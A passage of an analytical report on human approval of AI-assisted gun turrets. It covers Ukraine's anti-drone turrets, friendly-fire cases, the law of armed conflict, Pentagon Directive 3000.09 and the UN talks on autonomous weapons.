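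Deciding which targets should trigger the pause is hard. The Tornado met every criterion for a hostile missile, so a rule based on the machine's uncertainty might not have delayed the shot. Facts from outside the machine would have been a better trigger. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British, and that crews who couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane needed much stricter rules. For a turret, the trigger might be a friendly patrol nearby, a street full of civilians or a targeting box around a person instead of a drone.

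### Overruling the machine, and the price of waiting

Operators do overrule machines, so human approval is not always automatic. Even in the robot experiments, people kept their own answer in at least a third of the disagreements, and the cadets rejected most wrong advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. However, they were describing their own reasoning, and they might act differently with only seconds to decide.

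Overruling the machine helps only when the operator is right. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this with their own wrong judgement. Ding includes the same incident among his cases of poor software development, so the crew may not be solely to blame. Still, the incident shows that more human control would not have prevented every wrong shot.

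Holding fire can also kill people. The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews who hesitated over every alert might have spared the two aircraft but let a missile through.

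Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how many alerts are false and how dangerous the real ones are. If a wrong shot and a successful enemy attack count as equally bad, a pause does more good than harm when

f × r > (1 − f) × k

where f is the share of alerts that are false, r is the share of false alerts that the pause exposes, and k is the share of real attackers who succeed because of the pause.

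As an invented example, suppose 20 of every 100 alerts at a checkpoint are false. If a pause before firing lets the operator catch half of the false alerts but also lets 5 per cent of real attackers succeed, it prevents 10 wrong shots and allows 4 attacks. In a drone raid, perhaps only 2 of every 100 alerts are false, and the pause lets 10 per cent of the drones through. If the operator still catches half of the false alerts, the pause prevents 1 wrong shot and allows about 10 attacks. An army may also reasonably give a civilian's death more weight than damage to an armoured vehicle.

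Brookings reports a proposal by Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study, to make waiting safer by letting machines take more of the risk. An uncrewed vehicle can move closer or hold its fire to get a better look, since an enemy who shoots first destroys only equipment. That would suit a remote turret on an empty vehicle, but a crew beneath the gun, or soldiers relying on it for protection, would still be in danger during the delay.

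## What does use in combat show?

Remote turrets with targeting aids shot down dozens of Russian drones over Ukraine in 2026. Officials and companies announced these successes but did not report how often a turret fired at the wrong target or hurt someone on the ground. Their announcements are good evidence that the turrets can hit fast drones, but weak evidence about the risk of firing at the wrong target.

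### Ukraine's anti-drone turrets

In May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, showed a video of a turret firing at Russian drones in combat. According to his description, reported by the news site Censor.NET in *AI turret for intercepting enemy drones has seen combat use*, the turret detects drones, follows them and calculates their path, and the operator confirms with one press of a button. More than ten units were already using it.

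Ukraine also lets companies defend their own sites. By April, 20 companies had registered and two were operating, according to Reuters' *Private air defence takes off in Ukraine* (2026). One of them, Carmine Sky, runs a turret called Sky Sentinel, whose software aims a heavy machine gun. On 4 October President Zelensky announced that 12 turrets were in place where Russia's new jet-powered drones had been most active, including around Kyiv. Most interceptor drones are too slow to catch the jet-powered ones.

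The next day the Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that the turrets had shot down their first jet-powered drones. The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* quotes him as saying that artificial intelligence "has eliminated human error". Daily Sabah's *Ukraine using AI-enabled robot guns to counter Russian drones*, a report from the news agency AFP, quotes him as saying that the turrets use AI "to eliminate the human factor", which may mean only that software does the aiming. If so, the claim is plausible, since few people could hit a jet-powered drone by hand. But it would not cover errors of identification, and he gave no figures for errors in aiming or identification. He also told AFP that the turrets reach little more than a kilometre, need favourable conditions and are not "some kind of panacea".

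### What the counts include

By late October, turrets in the private scheme had destroyed more than 60 targets, according to a Defence Ministry statement in UA.News' *A private military company destroyed more than 60 aerial targets*. That total doesn't include hostile drones that escaped, or the birds, friendly drones and other harmless objects that the turrets fired at or spared, so it isn't enough to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

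Carmine Sky has claimed that its turrets are 85 per cent effective, according to *Турелі для протидії дронам РФ*, an April article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus (Фокус). The article does not say what this is a percentage of. It could be the share of drones hit among those fired at, or among all those that flew past. A company spokesman also says in the article that nothing that enters a turret's zone flies any further, which would make the figure 100 per cent.

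*Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога* (2026), on the Ukrainian site Інше ТВ, reposts a report by BBC journalists who visited the company's sites in November. By then Kyiv had 17 of the turrets. A company representative credited one of them with five targets, but qualified the figure with "if I'm not mistaken".

Developers say Sky Sentinel should be able to tell a bird from an attack drone, according to РБК-Україна's *У Києві працюють понад 12 турелей Sky Sentinel*. In field trials it hit targets a fifth the size of Russia's Shahed attack drones. A turret that fired at every large bird could still pass that test of aim. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) recommends that the Army adopt similar systems. Its executive summary lists short range and bad weather as limitations but gives no error rate.

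Officials in Kyiv discuss stray fire more openly than any other danger. Андрійко reports in *У Києві вже працюють автоматичні турелі* that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the president on defence technology, told residents to keep away from windows during air-raid alerts, partly because rounds that miss a drone fall back to the ground. The guns fire 750 to 850 rounds a minute, so a five-second burst sends up about 65 rounds. Carmine Sky promotes a new laser weapon as safer for people nearby than its gun turrets.

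Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an Air Force reserve officer, emphasizes the danger from falling wreckage more. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), he says the turrets fire only at targets in the air, but that a damaged drone's warhead can explode at window height as it falls. Neither man gives an injury count. Counting these injuries would be difficult, because someone hurt during a raid might have been struck by a turret's bullet, a piece of drone or a fragment from another weapon, and only an examination of the wound or the fragment could show which.

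### Who decides to fire?

Public accounts differ on what the operator does. Fedorov said that a person confirms each shot. Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* paraphrases Ihnat as saying that the turrets can open fire without an operator's direct intervention. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* describes an operator who monitors the system while the turret aims. The journalists at Carmine Sky's underground command post saw operators steer turrets with game controllers towards targets on a screen and open fire. Yet the journalists also wrote that the operator only has to press a button.

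The accounts may describe different turrets or different settings of the same one. It is therefore unclear whether the 60 successes came from people and software together or from software alone, so they provide little evidence of how well a human check performs.

An operator would also have little time for such a check. Carmine Sky gives the turret's effective range as 2 kilometres, which a drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour crosses in 18 seconds. The company says that fog cuts the range to 500 metres, which the same drone crosses in less than five seconds. A few operators control dozens of turrets from the command post, so one person may have to watch several guns during a raid. According to Фокус, most of the company's staff are civilians, including former couriers and taxi drivers. The company has published no test of how well they identify drones, and their previous jobs are not evidence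 that they do it badly.

### Friendly drones and aircraft

Ukrainian troops have shot down their own drones. In January 2026 Beskrestnov published a video of a Ukrainian crew destroying a Ukrainian-launched Switchblade 600, an expensive attack drone. The crew used interceptor drones, not a gun turret. According to the first account, they mistook it for a Russian model of similar shape. Новини Донбасу's *«Вогонь по своїх»* includes Beskrestnov's later, fuller explanation that Ukrainian jamming had cut the drone's control link, so it flew back to a reserve point and circled near Ukrainian positions. A monitoring system then marked it as hostile, and the crew intercepted it.

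In the later version, the crew misidentified the drone while using an aid. They had seconds to identify it, their commanders wanted immediate results, and they acted on a wrong label. A message from the unit that had launched the drone would have helped more than better eyesight or a sharper camera might have.

No one knows how often this happens. УНІАН's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони*, which relays a Business Insider article from May 2026, quotes a manager at the Ukrainian drone maker Frontline Robotics. He calls friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. He also defends the practice, saying it may be better to shoot down something like a drone when it is flying at you from less than 100 metres away. Some soldiers fire without trying to identify the drone, so not every friendly shootdown is a case of mistaken identity.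 A recognition aid would change these soldiers' decision only if it gave an answer almost at once.

A mistake in drone defence can also kill people in aircraft. In October 2026 a Ukrainian Telegram channel claimed that a Russian Su-35 fighter had shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter during a Ukrainian drone attack. *Russian Mi-8 helicopter reportedly shot down in friendly-fire incident over Voronezh Oblast* (Taradiuk, 2026) describes the claim as unconfirmed. According to УНН's *російський винищувач Су-35 дружнім вогнем збив свій вертоліт* (2026), the fighter's pilot mistook the helicopter for a drone, and three of the helicopter's crew died. This is a Ukrainian account of a Russian mistake, so it needs caution, and these reports don't establish what the pilot's instruments showed.

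Failing to fire at a real threat can also kill. In January 2024, a drone killed American soldiers at a base called Tower 22. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning to base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). An army that measured only wrong shots would count the decision not to fire as a success.

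### Turrets used against people

Ukraine also uses remote turrets against soldiers on the ground. In March 2026 the manufacturer DevDroid described an attack by its Droid TW 12.7, an unmanned vehicle with a heavy machine gun on a remote turret. According to the company's account, relayed by the news site Dagens, the vehicle drove up to a dugout held by Russian troops, fired until the position was "neutralised", and returned undamaged. The vehicle has software to help its operator identify targets, but the account omits who was in the dugout, whether anyone tried to surrender, and what the software contributed. The unit probably knew from reconnaissance that the dugout was Russian, in which case the operator needed little help from the software to identify the target.

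DevDroid has been more cautious about identification than about combat results. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* (autumn 2025), company representative Vadym says that its guns detect and follow people automatically but have no automatic firing option. The company fears that the software could fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, since both may wear the same uniform. He says the company could add this option but first needs more experience and more feedback from troops to learn when it would be safe. A company that sells automation has little reason to exaggerate this problem, so the admission is more credible than its account of a successful attack.

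The same gun can be used against both drones and infantry. In September a charity announced that a Ukrainian helicopter was using a remote gun called Khyzhak against Shahed drones. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds* adds that the gun also fits ground vehicles and fixed positions. A buyer could easily take its success against drones as evidence that it is suitable for use against infantry.

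### Why success against drones does not carry over

Attack drones come in a limited number of shapes, often appear against the sky and fly at speeds few birds reach. Radar can direct the turret toward them before its camera detects anything. Drones also can't surrender, so software that has correctly identified a Russian attack drone doesn't have to keep checking whether it is still a lawful target. A person is harder to identify because he may be standing, crawling, carrying a wounded friend or half hidden by a wall, and there may be no visible sign of which side he is on.

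Base rates differ even more. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, and during a raid most fast objects approaching Kyiv from the expected direction are probably hostile. If 950 of 1,000 objects were hostile during such a raid, and the operator in the earlier worked example approved every flag, about 2 of his 905 shots would be wrong. In a street where 50 of 1,000 people were hostile, 38 of his roughly 86 shots would be wrong. The error rates would probably also be worse in the street, because people are harder to classify.

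The sky near the front resembles that street more than the sky over Kyiv does, because both armies fly many similar drones there. The share of friendly objects could rise over Kyiv too, since Zelensky wants interceptor drones to work alongside the turrets.

Civilians face different risks when a turret fires at aerial targets than when it fires along a street. In air defence, an air-raid alert sends many people indoors before the turret fires, and the danger is that falling rounds and wreckage may hit people under the line of fire. In a street, the main danger is that the turret accurately shoots a civilian who has been mistaken for a fighter.

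Delay is also more dangerous against drones. A crew watching a dugout from an unmanned vehicle can often wait for minutes while risking only equipment. Approving every alert may therefore be sensible for a turret in Kyiv during a raid but terrible for the same gun at a checkpoint.

### Incidents outside Ukraine

Israel has placed remote weapons close to civilians. OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022) describes one in the West Bank city of Hebron that fires stun grenades, sponge-tipped bullets and tear gas. This automatically generated summary, from a database of AI incidents, records residents' fears of harm but no shot at a wrong target. OECD's *Israel Plans AI-Enabled Armed Robot Border Wall with Gaza* (2020) describes a plan for armed robots and the harm they might do.

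Inquiries into shootings near the Gaza fence give a better idea of what can go wrong at a guarded boundary, although the accounts describe troops and a tank crew, not remote gunners. In July 2019, Israeli soldiers killed a Hamas member who was trying to keep two Palestinians away from the fence. The army said, in a statement quoted in DW's *Israeli troops mistakenly shoot Hamas operative in Gaza* (2019), that the soldiers had misidentified him as an armed terrorist. An aid that detected weapons might have helped if he was unarmed, but it couldn't have shown the soldiers what he was trying to do.

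In another case, recognising a weapon would not have been enough to prevent the mistake. According to the army, soldiers fired at three men who had entered the zone beside the fence, one of them carrying an anti-tank missile launcher. JTA's *Israeli military* reports that a military investigation found that the two people killed, a 91-year-old farmer and his grandson, were civilians. If the army's account is right, software that correctly labelled the launcher would have made the soldiers more confident in a wrong conclusion.

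A third shooting was probably not a mistake about identity, so a targeting aid that correctly identified the men as farmers would probably not have prevented it. In May 2021 a platoon commander ordered a tank crew to fire a machine gun towards three Palestinian farmers near the fence, and one was wounded. *IDF to dismiss tank officer, soldier for wrongful shooting during Gaza fighting* (Shoval, 2021) reports that the army's inquiry found a breach of the rules of engagement and that the soldier apparently wanted to drive the men away from the border. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army discharged the commander.

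In the deadliest case covered here, an automated twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, South Africa, on 12 October 2007. Nobody had aimed the gun at them. According to the defence minister's account in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and technicians had just finished repairing one of them when it fired a burst lasting an eighth of a second.

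People at first suspected the software. ITWeb quoted a man named Young, who said he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times in earlier trials. Staff had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down. He had also heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control. However, Semono reports that the military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the link between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. The inquiry also found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Engelbrecht (2008) adds in *Software acquitted* that the inquiry and the police ruled out both a software fault and human negligence.

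The Lohatla accident belongs in a different category from wrong-target fire, because nobody misidentified a target and the burst was not a near miss at a proper one. Neither a recognition aid nor human approval of each engagement would have prevented it. The accident is a reason to inspect the machinery and keep people out of the gun's arc.

| Incident | Kind of failure | Was a targeting aid in use? |
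|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian Switchblade 600, 2026 | Misidentification | Yes, a monitoring system marked it hostile |
| Russian Mi-8 helicopter, 2026 (unconfirmed) | Misidentification | Not established |
| Hamas member at the Gaza fence, 2019 | Misidentification | Not established |
| Farmer and grandson near the Gaza fence | Misidentification | Not established |
| Three farmers near the Gaza fence, 2021 | Breach of the rules of engagement | Not established; tank crew |
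| Lohatla, South Africa, 2007 | Mechanical failure | Automated gun; the inquiry cleared the software |

These cases can't show which failure is most common. They became public because an army investigated, an adviser published a video or nine people died at once. When a gunner shoots at a harmless stranger and never learns of the mistake, no one records it.

### Why the field data are weak

Some of the evidence is secret. The developers of Sky Sentinel remain anonymous, and its maximum range is classified. There are good military reasons for this secrecy during a war, but it also stops outsiders from checking claims. It can also continue after those reasons no longer apply. Years after the Lohatla accident, a South African opposition party was still demanding the full report, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. The military considered the matter so sensitive that its chief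 would brief the new defence minister in person, if she asked.

Those who publish the results also have an interest in them. DevDroid sells the Droid, and Carmine Sky sells protection by Sky Sentinel. UNITED24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, raised about $3.3 million for 22 Sky Sentinels, and an outlet with the same name reports their successes. These interests don't make the announcements false, but they make a video of a drone exploding much more likely to appear than one of a turret firing at a bird.

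Some deaths are never fully investigated. In 2018 Gaza's health ministry said that Israeli troops had shot dead a 59-year-old farmer near the boundary. The army said its soldiers had fired warning shots at a suspect, who fled, and that it was checking whether anyone had been hit, according to Ynet's *IDF shoots dead Palestinian farmer near Gaza border*. At that stage, the death could have resulted from misidentification, a stray warning shot or a breach of the rules. The cause remains unclear unless someone recovers the bullet and questions the soldiers.

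Even accurate totals of drones destroyed do not show how much difference the turrets made. РБК-Україна's *У Києві встановили 12 турелей зі ШІ проти реактивних "Шахедів"* reports that Zelensky said in early October that Ukraine was stopping 50 to 55 per cent of jet-powered drones, and sometimes 60. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Ukrainian forces destroyed 871 of 1,126 such drones, or 77 per cent, in the week of 22 to 28 November. At the earlier rate of 55 per cent, they would have stopped about 620 that week, some 250 fewer. The private scheme's turrets had destroyed little more than 60 targets of all kinds by late October, so they are unlikely to explain most of the difference. Ukraine also used aircraft, missiles, jamming and interceptor drones, and Russia kept changing its tactics.

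### Records that would allow an estimate

A usable record would include every alert, even those that did not lead to a shot. For each one, an army would need the software's label and confidence value, a recording of the operator's screen, the operator's decision and the time taken to make it. It would also need to establish afterwards what the object was, using evidence other than the turret's label. British investigators could fault the Patriot's criteria for identifying a hostile missile because they knew which symbol the crew had seen.

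Some of the data needed to study these errors already exists. The BBC reports that Ukraine's army collects more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month, and UNIAN describes a layer of the army's Delta system that tracks Ukrainian drones. Matching those tracks with the turrets' firing times would show how often a turret fired while a friendly drone was in range, and at which drone. To measure stray fire, investigators would have to record the number of rounds in each burst, search the area where they fell and examine injuries, much as army doctors did in the wound surveys of earlier wars.

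The record would need to be large. If reviewers examined 60 engagements and found no wrong target, the true share of wrong shots could still be 5 per cent, because at that rate a run of 60 correct engagements would occur about one time in 20. To show with similar confidence that a crew fires at fewer than 1 per cent of harmless targets, the reviewers would need about 300 encounters with harmless targets without a shot at any of them. If the software repeats the same mistake with a certain kind of object, they would need more encounters, from several places.

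Reviewers would also need a comparison, which an army could get without taking a working aid away from crews under attack. Before switching on the labels at a site, the army could run the software for some weeks without showing gunners the labels, and store what it would have marked. Reviewers could then compare the gunners' decisions before and after they could see the labels. If the army chose at random which sites received the labels first, a change in the weather or in Russian tactics would affect both the sites with labels and those still waiting for them.

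## What do law and military policy require of the operator?

A turret gunner may attack enemy fighters and other military targets, but not civilians. The law of armed conflict has rules for when he can't tell which he is looking at, and a targeting aid doesn't change them. The fullest version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but its military manual contains similar duties.

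### One doubtful figure

Suppose a gunner guarding a checkpoint sees a man 400 metres away, crouching behind a low wall and holding something long. The software draws a box around him, labels him "armed person" and shows a confidence of 0.9.

The rule of distinction allows the gunner to fire only if the man belongs to the enemy's forces or is a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt about whether he is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires the gunner to treat him as one. The treaty doesn't define how much doubt is enough, and almost any identification at 400 metres leaves some. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Since a 2023 revision, the American manual has required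 commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise, but like the Protocol and the British declaration, it gives no percentage.

The gunner must also take feasible precautions, including doing what is practicable at the time to verify the target. He could zoom out, switch to the thermal camera, radio the nearest patrol or wait for the man to stand up. If the man is already shooting at a colleague, much less is feasible. Because the duty is to check, a gunner who ignores a working radio may have broken the rule even if the man turns out to be a fighter, while a gunner who checks everything he can may have complied even if he shoots a farmer.

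Parties to a conflict must also avoid disproportionate harm to civilians (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A gunner may have to hold fire on a man who is certainly a fighter if a family is sheltering behind the same wall.

Suppose the gunner decides to fire, and the man then stands up holding a spade. Article 57 of the Protocol requires the gunner to cancel or suspend the attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. He can do that only if he is still watching and can still stop the turret from firing. Automatic tracking that frees him to look elsewhere, or software that delays the shot until the aim is good, could make this duty harder to fulfill.

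The presumption of civilian status protects civilians, so it does little for a friendly soldier whom the gunner mistakes for an enemy. That soldier's safety depends mainly on rules of engagement, training and friend-identification aids. The Protocol's presumption for objects is narrower and covers things normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools, so it gives little guidance on an unidentified drone.

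### What may the gunner infer from the label?

The label "armed person" is some evidence that the man is holding a weapon, but it doesn't establish which side he is on, as with the armed shopkeeper discussed earlier. Bo (2025), a researcher in international law, argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems) that distinction and proportionality require judgements about context that go beyond recognising and classifying objects. Bo adds that many states accept that it is still hard to train software to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, or civilians who have stopped taking part in the fighting.

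Even when a targeting aid is designed to label enemies, a larger share of its labels are wrong where enemies are rare. A gunner who has just moved from a battlefield to a quiet town therefore has more legal reason to doubt the same label, though he may not realise this unless his commander tells him.

The gunner may use the label as a reason to look more closely, or alongside facts that the software doesn't have, such as a patrol's report of gunfire from behind that wall. A label that suggests the object is harmless, such as "spade", carries more weight by itself because it adds to the doubt, and doubt favours holding fire. The presumption offers some legal support for the rule suggested earlier, under which a gunner could cancel a shot because of a label but not fire because of one.

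### Does a software update need a new legal review?

An army should check that a turret is lawful before any gunner uses it. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention software, and lawyers can disagree about whether a program that only advises the gunner counts as a weapon. The case for reviewing such a program is strong when it is part of the turret and affects whom the gunner shoots.

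American policy is clearer about changes to weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires legal reviews when the armed forces acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It also requires testing of changes made after a system's first operational test. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the testing requirement covers changes produced by machine learning.

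But someone still has to decide whether an update is a modification. Suppose a supplier lowers the software's confidence threshold and changes nothing else, and the false-alarm rate doubles from 4 to 8 per cent. In the earlier example, a gunner who approves every flag would then fire at 72 harmless targets instead of 36.

A Pentagon memorandum of October 2026 encourages quick decisions about such changes in anti-drone weapons. According to an official release reposted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. The armed forces won't repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who refuse a request must explain why in writing,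 but the release mentions no such requirement for approvals. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a spokesperson said the anti-drone task force would not tolerate slow bureaucracy while the threat moves quickly.

The memorandum allows faster approval but doesn't authorise anyone to break the law. Reusing good test results can save lives if it gets a working defence to a base sooner. The danger is that results from tests against drones could be used to support a decision about turret software that also marks people.

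### Does Directive 3000.09 still stand?

The 2023 directive appears to remain in force, although a replacement is overdue. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms the order, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days.

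The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version. The 2023 version kept the same flexible standard, that weapons must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The Congressional Research Service quotes an American government paper explaining that what is "appropriate" can vary between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. The buyer therefore set the requirement for human approval in the call for CROWS recognition aids, and could drop it from a later contract without breaching the directive's general standard.

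The directive's requirements depend on who selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, according to DefenseScoop (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon, and a turret whose gunner chooses every target seems to be one too.

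Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must do so again before the armed forces field them. The directive makes exceptions that matter for turrets:

| How the turret works | Category | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator selects every target, and the turret has no autonomous mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Turret selects and fires at drones under supervision, to defend an occupied base or crewed vehicle against a sudden or massed attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
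| Turret selects and fires at people | Autonomous | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it for urgent military need |

An American turret could therefore fire at drones without anyone approving each shot and still not need this review. The exception covers only "materiel" (equipment) targets. Using the same automatic mode against infantry would need senior approval, so a small change in software settings could move a turret from the second row of the table to the third.

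A confirm-only turret is harder to classify. If the software finds a man and aims at him, a gunner who presses the button to approve has arguably selected the target, but he may have considered no other target and seen only what the software showed him. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions as it adds AI to weapons. For this turret, an update could specify what the operator must see and do before approval counts as selection.

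### What testing does the directive demand?

Even a semi-autonomous turret that needs no senior approval must have its hardware and software tested realistically. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that failures are unlikely and have limited effects. The turret must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

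The Department of Defense also requires a screen that trained operators can readily understand, and that clearly shows the system's status and which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine. The armed forces must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement and must monitor for changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests. Moving a turret from a desert base to a town should count as such a change.

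A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, suggests that some projects don't follow all of the Pentagon's guidance on AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the office's October report. Four of the 10 officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey doesn't show how often weapons breach Directive 3000.09, because the principles come from a 2021 memo rather than a binding instruction, some of the projects were at an early stage, and it covered only 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects.

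The Pentagon's plans may also reduce the operator's role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But an operator who only monitors would have to step in to prevent a shot, rather than approve it before the turret fires.

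### Britain's policy

British policy relies on a similarly flexible idea. Bo quotes the Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy, which makes teams of people and machines the "default approach" to using AI. The ministry has also rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

British policy rules out more than the American directive, which allows autonomous weapons that pass the Pentagon's review. But "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate", and the two policies may have much the same effect on a turret whose gunner approves every shot. They differ more clearly on legal reviews, which Britain must conduct under Article 36, a treaty obligation, while the Pentagon conducts its own under directives that it can rewrite.

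### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

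About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), even though its army depends on automated defences more than most armies do.

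A turret whose operator approves every shot would probably fall outside the instrument being negotiated. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and Anews contrasts these with remotely operated drones, whose operators may make all the decisions about targets and force. There is no final text yet, so states could still define human intervention so strictly that a gunner who only presses a button wouldn't count as intervening. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. Such a ban would stop an army from switching the turret to automatic fire against infantry, but it wouldn't stop the army from giving the gunner a poor recognition aid.

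Bo cites an argument by Turek and Moyes that a decision aid and an autonomous weapon work the same way until the moment of firing, because both match sensor data to a stored description of a target. If so, a treaty that covers only weapons that fire without human approval would leave out many of the errors that reach a turret gunner, though existing law would still apply to those errors.

### Who answers for an error the operator couldn't see?

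Those who rely on human approval argue that someone has judged each target and can answer for the decision. Under the June 2026 memorandum, commanders at every level likewise remain personally accountable, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). With this accountability, a gunner who knows he may have to explain a shot has a reason to check the target again, and investigators have someone to question.

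Bo replies that a person in the loop might not exercise any real judgement. Her main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as possible targets for bombing. One source told the magazine *+972* that they normally spent only about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that it was a man. This is one anonymous account, and it concerns planned air strikes, which usually allow more time than a turret gunner has.

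She also draws on Jonathan Kwik's work on "forced errors", in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier failures in the system made it inevitable. Suppose a supplier has set the recognition threshold too low, a commander has demanded faster engagements, and the gunner sees a blurred image of a man labelled "armed person" for two seconds. If the gunner fires and kills the man, he appears to have caused the death, though he may have had less power to prevent it than the supplier or the commander.

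Bo cites studies of air accidents which found that pilots were still blamed even as automation took over more of the flying. Military inquiries don't always blame the operator. For example, after a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003, US investigators cleared the crew of negligence.

Criminal law may also protect a gunner who makes an honest mistake. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so a gunner who believes he is shooting at a fighter is usually not guilty of it. Bo predicts that prosecutors will move towards charges based on known risks and failures of supervision, which would put operators who approve a machine's choices at greater legal risk. She writes that nobody has yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

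The two sides disagree less when responsibility depends on what each person could have known and changed. A gunner can be held responsible for ignoring a radio warning, a commander for allowing two seconds to decide when there was time for twenty, and an official for accepting software without testing it on local vehicles. Bo raises the possibility that programmers and legal reviewers could also be criminally responsible, but it would be difficult to prove which of their decisions caused a particular death.

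### Should fewer deaths settle the matter?

Bo wrote her article in reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons. Heller argues that people are biased, frightened and angry in ways that machines are not, and that autonomous weapons should therefore misidentify fewer targets. Soldiers already go unpunished when they honestly mistake a lorry for a tank or when a missile malfunctions. In his view, a gap in accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap for human soldiers.

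Bo has several objections to comparing human error with machine error. Armies mostly use machines together with people, so comparing a soldier with a machine doesn't reflect how they fight. A machine's accuracy on a test sample may not hold in a new place. Armed forces publish no good statistics on human error, so there is nothing to compare the machine with. States also haven't agreed on an acceptable error rate, and Bo asks whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at 50 per cent or only at 70.

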